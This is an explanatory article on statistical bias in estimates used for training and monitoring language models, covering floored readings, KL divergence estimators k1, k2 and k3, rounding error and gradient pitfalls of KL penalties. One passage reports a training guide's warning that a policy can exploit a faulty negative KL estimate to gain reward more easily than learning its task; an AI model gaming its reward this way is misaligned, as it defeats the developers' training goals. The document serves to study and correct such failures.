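# Biased but plausible-looking numbers in AI training signals and safety monitoring

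## Why an estimate that always looks possible may be wrong on average

Developers train and monitor AI models using quantities that nobody can compute exactly, such as the average quality of a model's answers, its distance from an earlier version of itself, and the rate at which it misbehaves. These are averages over far more outputs than anyone could generate, so developers estimate them from a sample. The estimates scatter around the true value, so some are impossible, such as a negative distance, and others are large enough to outweigh everything else in a training step. Developers usually prevent such values by replacing negative ones with zero, capping large ones, or using a formula that cannot produce them. Each resulting number looks reasonable, but their average may still be wrong, and in many problems statisticians can prove that it must be.

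### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a rule that turns sampled data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Its bias is the difference between its average guess, over all the samples that could have been drawn, and the true value. An unbiased estimator has zero bias whatever the true value is. An estimator's variance measures how much its guesses vary from sample to sample. Because bias is a property of the rule, a single guess from an unbiased estimator can be far from the truth, and no one can tell from that guess alone whether the rule is biased.

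Statisticians often combine bias and variance into the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. It equals the square of the bias plus the variance. An estimator with a bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has a mean squared error of 3, so by this measure it is better than an unbiased estimator with a variance of 4.

Accepting some bias can reduce an estimate's error. To estimate the variance of normally distributed data, textbooks divide the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, which gives an unbiased answer. Dividing by n gives an answer that is too low on average but, as Hardy points out in *An Illuminating Counterexample*, has a smaller mean squared error. With ten observations and a true variance of 1, that error falls from about 0.22 to 0.19. Lévy argues in *Is unbiasing estimators always justified?* that the pattern is widespread, and that many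 unbiased estimators have a simple biased variant that is closer to the truth.

Requiring an estimator to be unbiased can also produce nonsense. Hardy takes a count X of random events in some interval, such as calls to a switchboard in a minute, and uses it to estimate the probability that two such intervals will pass with no events. Exactly one unbiased estimator exists, and it equals 1 when X is even and −1 when X is odd. The estimated probability of two silent minutes is therefore 1 after a minute with 200 calls and −1 after a minute with three. The biased estimate e^(−2X) is far better. The textbook *Introduction to probability and statistics* (2024) has a milder case, in which an unbiased estimator returns a value that the observed sample rules out.

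A biased estimate can be reasonable, but the case for using one is strongest for a single guess. Averaging n independent guesses divides the variance by n but doesn't change the bias, and AI training and monitoring average many guesses.

### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Many of these estimates come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt. The grade is called the reward, and it may come from a human judge, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. An output's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt.

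A policy gradient is the direction to move a model's parameters to raise the average reward. To estimate it, software takes each sampled output y and computes the direction that would raise log π(y), where π(y) is the policy's probability for that output. It multiplies this direction by the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, and averages the results. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, provided that the baseline does not depend on the output it is applied to. This works because the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own outputs equals the gradient of the sum of all output probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero, and adding the same constant to every reward does not change the estimate on average.

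Training on reward alone can make a policy's outputs very different from ordinary, readable text. Many methods therefore penalize the policy for differing from a reference model, usually a fixed copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if both models assign the same probability to every output.

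Individual terms in that average can be negative, however. Suppose the policy answers "yes" 60% of the time and the reference model does so 50% of the time. A sampled "yes" contributes log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and a sampled "no" contributes log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The weighted average is about 0.02, but about four in ten samples give a negative estimate of a distance that can't be negative. If an engineer replaced every −0.22 with zero, no estimate would be negative, but the average would rise to about 0.11, more than five times the true divergence.

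### What follows from never going below zero

The problem in that logarithm example can also arise with any quantity that can be zero but not negative, when the estimator never returns a negative value.

Suppose an estimator never returns a negative number. When the true value is zero, its estimates can average zero only if they are all zero, because no negative estimate can offset a positive one. To be unbiased, it must therefore return zero for every data set that could arise when the true value is zero. Now suppose the same data sets could also arise, with different probabilities, when the true value is 1. The estimate depends only on the data, so it is still always zero, and its average is zero instead of 1. The estimator can be right on average at either true value, but not at both.

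Somekh-Baruch, Leshem and Saligrama (2016), in *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems*, proved the general version. No estimator that returns only allowed values is unbiased across the whole set of them if two conditions hold. First, the set must have an extreme point, meaning a value that does not lie between two other allowed values. Zero is an extreme point of the non-negative numbers, and 0 and 1 are extreme points of the range of a probability. Second, there must be another allowed value such that any collection of data sets with some chance of arising under one of the two values also has some chance of arising under the other. Every closed and bounded set with more than one member has an extreme point, so the result covers most constrained problems in practice.

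The share of heads in a series of coin tosses is a familiar exception to the theorem. It is an unbiased estimate of p, the coin's unknown probability of landing heads, and it always lies between 0 and 1. This is possible because the data are certain at the extremes. A coin with p = 0 never lands heads, so its estimate is always zero. The estimate can still be positive for other coins because they can produce sequences that a coin with p = 0 cannot. The same exception covers k3, an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence that is never negative, because it equals zero on every sample when the policy and the reference model coincide.

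Somekh-Baruch and colleagues give another example that shows how narrow the exception is. An analyst has normally distributed readings with mean zero and wants to estimate their variance. The average of the squared readings is unbiased and never negative, and when the true variance is zero, every reading is exactly zero, as the exception requires. But suppose the analyst knows that the instrument always adds some noise, so that the variance is at least some positive number c, and requires every estimate to be at least c. Readings with variance c look much like readings with a slightly larger variance, so no estimator that meets this requirement is unbiased.

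A decade later, Do and Lozano (2026), in *Cramer-Rao Bound for Arbitrarily Constrained Sets*, reached the same conclusion from a weaker condition. Any data that could occur at some other allowed value must also be possible at the extreme point, but the reverse need not hold. Do and Lozano also show that estimates can be unbiased if they may fall outside the allowed set. Their example is a point known to lie on a sphere of radius 1 and observed with noise. Moving each noisy observation to the nearest point on the sphere gives estimates that are all possible, but their average lies inside the sphere. Multiplying the estimates by the right constant corrects the average but moves every estimate off the sphere.

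### Converting unbiased estimates into non-negative ones

Instead of replacing negative estimates with zero, an engineer could look for an algorithm that combines several unbiased estimates, with some added randomness, into one number that is never negative and still right on average. In *On Nonnegative Unbiased Estimators*, Jacob and Thiery (2015) worked out when such an algorithm exists. They were interested because some simulation methods in Bayesian statistics give answers free of systematic error when supplied with non-negative unbiased estimates of a probability density, but cannot use negative estimates directly.

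If the inputs may take any real value, no algorithm can produce estimates that are never negative and always correct on average. This holds even if the engineer knows that the true value is greater than 1, so closeness to zero is not the cause. The proof uses rare, extreme inputs. Suppose an algorithm works and its readings average 2, so that its output also averages 2. Now suppose each reading has a one in a thousand chance of being replaced by −998. The readings then average 0.999 × 2 − 0.998 = 1, so the output must average 1 as well. But if the algorithm uses ten readings, about 99 runs in 100 contain no replacement, and those runs alone contribute 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 to the average output. The other runs would have to contribute −0.98, which is impossible because the output is never negative. For an algorithm that uses more readings, or a random number of them, rarer and larger replacements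 give the same contradiction.

Known limits on the inputs exclude replacements like −998, so they make some non-negative unbiased estimates possible. With a known lower limit, Jacob and Thiery can build such estimates for some increasing functions of the true value, including its exponential, but not for its reciprocal. With a lower limit a and an upper limit b, they show that a continuous function f that is not zero everywhere has such an estimate exactly when f(x) ≥ ε·min((x − a)ⁿ, (b − x)ⁿ) for some positive ε and some whole number n. The function may therefore touch zero only at the limits, and may not approach zero there faster than some power of the distance. The reciprocal meets this condition if both limits are positive. Even then, the algorithm may be of little use, because it finishes with probability 1 but its expected running time can be infinite.

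### How large the error is

Normally distributed noise has no limits, so these constructions don't help with it, but the bias from flooring readings at zero is easy to calculate. Suppose the true value is zero and each reading is pure noise with standard deviation σ. Half of the readings are negative, and flooring turns them into zeros. The positive half keep their values, which average σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. A monitor that floors its readings therefore reports an average of half that, σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, when the true value is zero.

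When the true value is zero, the floor still improves a single reading. It halves the mean squared error, from σ² to σ²/2, because it moves every negative reading to the correct value. The floor becomes a problem when many readings are averaged. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error), again for a true value of zero.

| Readings averaged | No floor | Floor each reading, then average | Average, then floor the result |
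|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |
| 4 | 0.50σ | 0.49σ | 0.35σ |
| 25 | 0.20σ | 0.42σ | 0.14σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.40σ | 0.07σ |

With up to four readings, flooring each one at zero does no harm by this measure. With five or more, it is worse than leaving the negative values alone, and more data can't bring the error below 0.40σ. Flooring only the average leaves a bias that shrinks as the number of readings grows. The same arithmetic applies to a training loss floored at zero.

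The error also depends on the true value. If the true value is σ, few readings fall below zero and the floored average is about 1.08σ. At 2σ, the excess is under 0.01σ. The error is largest near zero, where someone checking whether anything is there at all most needs a reliable answer.

Chemists and radiation scientists met this problem long before AI developers did. Horwitz (2000), in *Reporting Low-level Analytical Data*, gives ten measurements of a trace substance, in micrograms: 2, −2, −1, 4, 3, −3, 1, −1, 0 and 2. They average 0.5, with a standard error of 0.72, so the substance may well be absent. Setting the negative readings to zero raises the average to 1.2 and lowers the standard error to 0.47, so a reader applying the usual rule of two standard errors would conclude that the substance is present. Horwitz, then at the US Food and Drug Administration, answers the objection that concentrations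 cannot be negative by saying that instruments measure signals, which scatter above and below zero when the substance is absent. He recommends reporting every value as measured. George Chabot gave similar advice about radioactivity in 2017, answering a reader's question for the Health Physics Society. He said that leaving out negative results makes a set of samples look more radioactive than it is.

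Some formulas have a built-in floor, so this can happen even when nobody applies one. Neuroscientists compare patterns of brain activity by the squared distance between them, and measurement noise inflates that distance because squaring turns errors of either sign into positive contributions. *Representational models* describes a remedy in which the researcher splits the data into two independent parts, computes the difference between the patterns in each part, and multiplies one difference by the other instead of squaring either. The errors in the two parts are unrelated, so their product averages zero and the estimate is unbiased. As the theorem leads us to expect, the corrected estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true squared distance. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* notes that when two patterns are truly identical, the corrected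 estimates spread symmetrically around zero, so about half of them are negative.

### Numbers that steer training and numbers that people read

Whether this bias matters depends on how the number is used. An algorithm may optimize it by changing the model's parameters to raise or lower it, or a person may use it to make a decision. Value bias is the average error in the number itself, while gradient bias is the average error in the direction that optimizing the number moves the parameters.

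If a reward is 5 points too high for every output, its value is biased but the training gradient is not, because the extra 5 points cancel when the algorithm subtracts the baseline. But anyone who uses the average reward to decide whether the model is good enough to release is relying on a number that is 5 points too high. Conversely, differentiating an unbiased estimate can produce a gradient that is wrong on average, as happens with some estimates of the KL divergence, and a chart of the estimate would not show the error.

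A bias that is the same for every output does not change which outputs training favours, but a floor on the reward adds a bias that grows with the noise. Suppose one answer to a prompt has a true reward of 0.5 and a noise of 0.1, while another has a true reward of zero and a noise of 2. If the noisy rewards are floored at zero, the first answer still averages 0.5 but the second averages 0.8, so training favours the worse answer because its score is less reliable. This becomes serious over thousands of updates, because an error that always points the same way accumulates while random errors in direction largely cancel.

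A constant bias matters little to someone who watches a chart only for changes. But the bias from a floor changes with the noise. If σ doubles while the true value stays at zero, the floored average rises from 0.40 to 0.80 of the old σ, so the chart shows an increase when only the measurement has become noisier.

In a medical statistics paper, *Estimating misclassification error*, Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012) tested ways of estimating how often a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, will be wrong on new cases. One method, bootstrap cross-validation, resamples the data with repetition before holding out cases for testing, so copies of a test case can remain among the training cases and make the estimated error too low. In simulations with five predictors and 50 cases, classifiers with a true error rate of 38% had an average estimated rate of 27%. On an easier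 problem, the true rate was 9.7% and the estimate 7.7%. The estimates were good enough to tell which problem was harder, but anyone using them to decide whether the classifier was safe to use on the harder one would have expected 27 mistakes in every hundred cases instead of 38.

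## Estimating how far a model has moved from its reference

The KL divergence is one of the numbers developers check most often during reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that practitioners watch its curve and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Software often records the KL even when training doesn't penalize it. Lambert shows KL logs from a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with the penalty weight set to zero, and notes that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an older guide to its TRL training library, recommends keeping the value between 0 and 10.

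The usual measure is the KL divergence to the reference, KL(policy‖reference). Swapping the two models gives a different number, the KL from the reference, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's.

### Three estimates from one output

An exact calculation would need a term for every possible text, so software samples outputs from the policy, computes an estimate from each and averages them. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three such estimates, and training libraries still use the post's names for them. All three start from the ratio r, the reference model's probability for the sampled output divided by the policy's.

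The first estimate, k1, is −log r. Its average over the policy's outputs is, by definition, the KL to the reference, so it is unbiased. It is negative when r is greater than 1, that is, when the reference model gives the output a higher probability than the policy does. Such outputs exist whenever the models differ, because each model's probabilities sum to one. The positive and negative values largely cancel in the average, which makes k1 noisy when the true divergence is small.

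The second, k2, is ½(log r)². It is never negative, and each sample measures how far apart the two probabilities are, whichever is larger. But the average of k2 is a different measure of distance than the KL divergence. The two are often close because, as Schulman explains, both belong to a family called f-divergences, and any two members with the same curvature at r = 1 nearly agree when the models are nearly equal.

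The third estimator, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's outputs is the sum of π(y) × ref(y)/π(y), where ref(y) is the reference model's probability for y. The π(y) cancels, leaving the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is 1. So r − 1 averages zero, and −log r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any constant λ. Statisticians call r − 1 a control variate. It is positive exactly when k1 is negative, so the two partly offset each other.

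Schulman sets λ to 1, which gives k3 = r − 1 − log r. The line r − 1 touches the curve log r at r = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, so k3 is never negative. Any other λ makes the expression change sign at r = 1, so it can be negative. The same reasoning gives r log r − (r − 1), which also uses the policy's samples and is an unbiased, never-negative estimate of the KL from the reference.

Expanding k3 in powers of log r gives ½(log r)² + (log r)³/6 + ⋯. The first term is k2, so k2 is biased because it omits the later terms, and it is off by their average.

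In the earlier example, the policy answers "yes" 60% of the time and the reference model does so 50% of the time:

| Sampled answer | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (60% of samples) | 0.83 | 0.1823 | 0.0166 | 0.0157 |
| No (40% of samples) | 1.25 | −0.2231 | 0.0249 | 0.0269 |
| Weighted average | 1.00 | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |

The averages of k1 and k3 equal the true divergence, and the average of k2 is 1% too low. The standard deviation is 0.199 for k1, about ten times the true divergence, and 0.0055 for k3.

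### Why k3 can be unbiased

The k3 estimate is an exception to the theorem of Somekh-Baruch and colleagues because it is zero on every sample when the models are identical. This depends on knowing r exactly. The data include both models' probabilities for each output, so if r differs from 1 on any sample, the models are not identical.

The exception does not apply when an auditor lacks those probabilities and sees only texts written by two closed models. Two identical models could have written the same texts as two slightly different ones, so no estimate of the models' divergence can be both unbiased and never negative.

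Noise in the probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose two separate programs compute the probabilities, and log r has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the models are identical, k1 still averages zero, but k3 averages about σ²/2. Measurement noise inflates squared distances between patterns of brain activity in the same way.

### Schulman's tests and longer texts

Schulman drew ten million samples to compare the estimates on pairs of normal distributions with variance 1. The means differed by 0.1 in one test, for a true KL of 0.005, and by 1 in the other, for a true KL of 0.5. Standard deviations are in multiples of the true KL:

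| Estimate | Bias at KL 0.005 | Standard deviation at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Standard deviation at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

To get a standard error of 10% of the true KL at the smaller divergence, a developer would need 40,000 samples with k1 but only about 200 with k3. At the larger divergence, they would need 400 with k1 and about 290 with k3. For these distributions, k2's relative bias is half the true KL, so at a KL of 2 its average would be twice the true value.

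Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2. For normal distributions with equal variance, however, k3 has lower variance than k1 only when the true KL is below about 0.63, slightly above the value in the second test. If the true KL is D, the variance is 2D for k1 and e^(2D) − 1 − 2D for k3. At a KL of 2, the standard deviation is 2.0 for k1 and 7.0 for k3.

A long text can easily exceed that level, but software can avoid the problem by applying k3 to each token (a word or part of a word) and adding the results. The sum is still unbiased if the policy generated every token. The next table gives standard deviations for an idealized text in which each token behaves like an independent sample from Schulman's first test.

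| Tokens | True KL | k1 | k3 on the whole text | k3 on each token, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.2 | 148 | 0.22 |

### When k3 depends on outputs that the policy rarely produces

The variance of k3 can be infinite even when the divergence is small. Let the policy be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reference have the same mean and variance v. Then r is e^(x²(1 − 1/v)/2)/√v, which grows very fast as x moves away from 0 if v is above 1. The average of r² is proportional to the integral of e^(x²(1/2 − 1/v)), so it and the variance of k3 are infinite if v is 2 or more. The variance of k1 is (1 − 1/v)²/2, which stays below one half for all such v. At v = 2, the true KL is only 0.097, and k1 has a standard deviation of 0.35.

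With a finite choice of tokens, the variance is finite, but k3 can still give misleading estimates. Suppose the reference model chooses between two tokens equally often and, after training, the policy chooses the second only once in a million times. The true KL is 0.693. On the first token, r is 0.5, so k1 is 0.693 and k3 is 0.193. On the second token, r is 500,000, and k3 is about as large. These rare values raise the expected value of k3 to the true KL, so k3 is unbiased, but 99 in 100 samples of 10,000 tokens contain none of them and give an average of 0.193, which is far too low.

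In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. k1 averaged 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16. k3, applied to whole texts, averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's large variance to negative reviews, which are still probable under the reference model but which the policy seldom writes.

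They attribute the gap between the averages to numerical instability in computing r. Because k3 minus k1 is always r − 1, a gap of −0.48 means that r averaged 0.52 in the samples instead of 1. Having too few negative reviews in the samples could also contribute, since that would lower the average of r.

### Negative KL as a warning

The average of k1 over a large sample should be close to the true divergence, which is never negative, so a clearly negative average indicates a fault. This often happens because the outputs came from a different distribution than the one whose probabilities the software recorded. Hugging Face's guide lists two settings that can cause this mismatch.

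Top-k sampling restricts the generator to the k most probable tokens, but the software records the probabilities from before this restriction. If the policy spreads its probability more evenly than the reference model does, its top tokens are less probable under the policy than under the reference. Because the generator chooses only those tokens, k1 is repeatedly negative.

With a minimum length, the generator ignores the token that ends the text until the text is long enough. Suppose the reference model gives that token a probability of 10%. The policy raises it to 90% and reduces all the others in proportion. The generator writes exactly the same text as before, but the recorded probability of each token is now a ninth of the reference model's, and k1 is log(1/9), or about −2.2. (The guide describes the opposite shift, away from the ending token, but that would make k1 positive.)

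A faulty KL estimate can also change what the policy learns. In the guide's setup, the total reward is the original reward minus β times the estimated KL, where β is the penalty's weight, so a negative estimate adds reward. In the minimum-length example, 20 forced tokens give an estimate of −44. With β at 0.05, the policy gains 2.2 points of reward for the same output. The guide warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the task. Hugging Face recommends sampling from the policy's full distribution, with no minimum length.

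When the estimate becomes too negative, TRL prints a warning that this "might be a precursor for failed training". In *Unstable PPO training*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user reports getting this warning with a KL of −5529.82 while training a small Gemma model to answer questions. The run soon stopped because some of its values became undefined. Setting a minimum length didn't help, and lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure.

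A fault that large would be obvious with k3 as well. If the total came from 500 tokens with equal shares, k1 would be about −11 for each, and k3 would be about 60,000. Milder faults are harder to notice. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and a faulty sampler always picks the first:

| | KL to the reference |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.223 |
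| k1 with the faulty sampler | −0.470 |
| k3 with the faulty sampler | 0.130 |

Both estimates are wrong, but only the k1 estimate, −0.470, is an impossible value. With a correct sampler, the average of k1 over 100 tokens would be negative less than once in 2,000 times, so a developer who saw −0.470 would have good reason to inspect the sampler. The other estimate, 0.130, is plausible for a policy that has moved slightly.

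The faulty sampler does not always give an impossible value, however. If the two models exchange probabilities, so that the policy has 0.8 and 0.2, the same sampler gives a k1 of 0.470, which is plausible but more than twice the true KL of 0.193. The average of r is a better check, because it should be 1 when the sampler is correct. It is 1.6 in the first case and 0.625 in the second. If software already records the averages of k1 and k3, subtracting the k1 average from the k3 average gives the average of r minus 1.

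PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a TorchRL documentation page, says the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the user supplies as the policy's. The faulty sampler violates this condition. With tokens from any other source, the result is still never negative, but it doesn't estimate the KL divergence between the policy and the reference in either direction.

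Large training systems often break this condition slightly. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the machines that generate text often run an older copy of the policy, and that their software computes slightly different probabilities even when the parameters are the same. Amini and colleagues correct for older copies by multiplying each sample's estimate by the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one.

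### Other estimates that are never negative

The simplest alternative is to replace negative values of k1 with zero. Zhang notes that this makes the estimate biased. In Schulman's first test, setting each negative sample to zero would raise the average from 0.005 to about 0.042. Averaging 100 samples first, and setting the result to zero only if it was negative, would give about 0.007 on average. With 10,000 samples, the bias would be negligible.

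In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) floor one of their estimates only after averaging, and prove that it still converges to the true divergence. They also study an estimate that needs no floor, for cases where the software can sample from one distribution, such as a base model, and can compute the probabilities of the other only up to a constant factor. The software draws N outputs, weights each by the ratio of the second distribution's probability to the first's, scales the weights to sum to 1, and measures how uneven the scaled weights are.

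That estimate always lies between 0 and log N. With a single output it is always zero, and it cannot reach a KL of 6.76 with fewer than about 860 outputs. Phan and colleagues prove that its average exceeds the true KL by less than log 2, or about 0.69, for any N. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15.

Another option uses the probabilities of many tokens instead of only the sampled one. Zhang describes a version that keeps the K most probable tokens and merges the rest into one category. This estimate is never negative, but it misses any difference within the merged category. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Keeping only the first token and merging the other two gives an estimate of zero, although the KL from the first model to the second is 0.051.

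To generate a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. Amini and colleagues use all these probabilities to compute the exact KL between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text, then add up the results. Only the choice of text is still random. Replacing a random term with its exact average is called Rao–Blackwellization. The resulting estimate is unbiased, and its variance is no higher than k1's. It is also never negative, because each term is an exact divergence.

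In the film-review experiment, this estimate averaged 6.76, the same as k1, but its standard deviation was 0.11 instead of 0.16. This cut the variance by slightly more than half, which would take about twice as many samples with k1. Amini and colleagues also trained 18 models with each method, using gradient versions of the two estimates. The new method produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

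The calculation adds little computation to generating the text, but it needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and Zhang points out that storing a full distribution for every generated token takes a lot of space. It also doesn't reveal a faulty sampler. In the two-token example, it returns the correct 0.223 whichever token the sampler picks. In a longer text, the fault would still determine which positions enter the sum, and every term would look normal.

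### Rounding error when the models are nearly equal

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, and the 16-bit format BF16 keeps two or three. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are almost identical, so their KL divergence is the tiny amount left after much larger numbers cancel.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) showed that standard code loses small differences between models when it converts each model's raw scores into probabilities separately. The resulting errors can produce a training gradient even between identical models. *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, 2026) then found related problems in the KL divergence and in k1, k2 and k3.

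If two log-probabilities near −1 differ by 10⁻⁸, the 32-bit format rounds them to the same number and all three estimates become zero. Subtracting the models' raw scores first can preserve the difference. Even then, k3 can be wrong because it subtracts log r from r − 1. These are almost equal, and the result should be only about ½(log r)². When log r is −10⁻⁸, the computed k3 is zero instead of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Amos avoids this by computing the small remainder directly from a series.

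An error of 10⁻¹⁷ has no practical effect on a chart, but errors are much larger at lower precision. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.008. If log r is 0.003 and the software rounds every step to BF16, r becomes exactly 1, and the computed k3 is −0.003. The true value is 0.0000045, and k3 is never supposed to be negative.

Rounding error remains a problem even when the KL is summed over the whole vocabulary, as Amini and colleagues do, because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Amos makes each term non-negative by adding a correction, and the corrections sum to zero over the vocabulary. The same correction turns k1 into k3, where it reduces sampling noise rather than rounding error. The corrected formulas can overflow when the models are far apart, so software must then switch back to the ordinary ones. Amos tested the arithmetic in 32-bit precision but did not measure its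 effect on training. In BF16, rounding errors can matter even when the KL is only plotted on a chart, because the KL of a 1,000-token text is the sum of 1,000 terms whose errors may not cancel.

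## What a KL penalty trains when its estimate is differentiated

Software can plot the KL divergence using only an estimate of its value, but to penalize the divergence it also needs the gradient, which it uses to change the model's parameters so that the divergence shrinks. Many programs get this gradient by differentiating the estimate. Tang and Munos showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate is unbiased. They found the practice in open-source training libraries, including TRL, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, a popular training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's mean and standard deviation.

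### Why the gradient can be wrong when the value is right

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p and pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The payout is an unbiased estimate of p. Raising p by 0.01 raises the average payout by 0.01, so the true gradient is 1. But each payout is a fixed number, so its derivative with respect to p is zero. That derivative leaves out the effect of p on how often the coin lands heads.

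A KL estimate has the same problem in a less obvious form. The KL to the reference averages log(π(y)/ref(y)) over the policy's outputs, so the policy's probabilities appear inside the logarithm and also determine how often each output occurs. A change to the policy's parameters affects both. If k is an unbiased estimate computed from one output, the product rule gives

∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k·∇log π(y).

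The term ∇k measures how the estimate changes for a fixed output. The term k·∇log π(y) measures how the mix of outputs changes, and it has the same form as a policy gradient with k in place of the reward.

Machine-learning software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which traces a number back through the arithmetic that produced it. By the time the software computes k, the sampled output is a fixed list of tokens, and no arithmetic connects that list to the probabilities it was sampled from. Differentiating k therefore gives ∇k and leaves out the other term.

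### The gradients of k1, k2 and k3

The estimate k1 is log π(y) − log ref(y). The reference model doesn't change, so the derivative is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. The same fact lets an algorithm subtract a baseline from the reward without biasing the policy gradient. Differentiating k1 as a penalty therefore adds noise to every update but, on average, does not pull the policy toward the reference model, and increasing the penalty's weight only increases the noise.

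The derivative of k2, or ½(log r)², is log(π(y)/ref(y))·∇log π(y). This is k1 times ∇log π(y), the term of the KL gradient that differentiating k1 leaves out. The only other term, the derivative of k1, averages zero, so the derivative of k2 is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient of the KL to the reference, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

The derivative of k3, or r − 1 − log r, is (1 − r)·∇log π(y). When this is averaged over samples from π, the ∇log π(y) term is zero. In the −r·∇log π(y) term, π(y) cancels, as it did for k3's value, which leaves −Σ ref(y)·∇log π(y), the gradient of KL(ref‖π). A program that differentiates k3 therefore reports an estimate of KL(π‖ref) but trains the model to reduce KL(ref‖π). *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, also finds that k3 has the right value but the wrong gradient, and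 that the reverse is true of k2.

All of k3's restraining effect comes from r − 1, the control variate that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying r − 1 by a constant λ leaves the KL estimate unbiased, but the average gradient becomes λ times the gradient of the KL from the reference. An engineer who changed λ to get a smoother chart would also change the strength of the penalty. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularization incidental.

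The next table gives the average gradients with respect to the log-odds of "yes" for a model that answers only "yes" or "no". A positive gradient means that the penalty lowers the policy's chance of "yes" towards the reference model's.

| Policy's chance of "yes" | Reference's chance of "yes" | k1 | k2 (correct) | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 99% | 50% | 0 | 0.045 | 0.490 |
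| 50% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.727 | 0.499 |

When the models are close, differentiating k3 gives almost the correct gradient. In the middle row, the policy has nearly stopped giving an answer that the reference model gives half the time, and k3 pulls it back more than ten times as hard as it should. In the last row, the policy often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gives, and k3 pulls it back less than a third as hard as it should. If the reference model's chance of "yes" were one in a million, the correct gradient would double to 3.45, while k3's would stay at 0.50.

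### The best policy under each penalty

Training with a KL penalty seeks the policy with the highest average reward minus β times the divergence. If R(y) is the reward for output y, the best policy under a penalty on the KL to the reference is

π(y) = ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the penalty is on the KL from the reference, the best policy is

π(y) = β·ref(y)/(c − R(y)),

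where c is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities again sum to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the intended penalty can multiply an output's probability by at most e^(1/β). The accidental penalty has no such limit, because c can be so close to the highest reward that the denominator is tiny.

Suppose one output has a reward of 1 and every other output has a reward of 0. The table gives the probability of the rewarded output under the best policy.

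| β | Reference's probability | Penalty on KL to the reference | Penalty on KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 50.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 12.9% | 80.0% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9998% | 95.0% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 95.0% |

Under the intended penalty, a rewarded output that is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference model generally stays far rarer after training, unless β is small. Under the accidental one, the rewarded output ends up with a probability of about 1 − β, however rare it was. At β = 0.05, the intended penalty is the less restrictive of the two. It lets the policy put almost all its probability on the rewarded output, while the accidental penalty keeps about 5% on the other outputs. The accidental penalty has this effect because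 it averages over the reference model's outputs and grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing them approaches zero.

These are the policies that training would reach if it ran to convergence with exact averages. In practice, training can reinforce only the outputs it samples, so a policy that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the rewarded output may never produce it.

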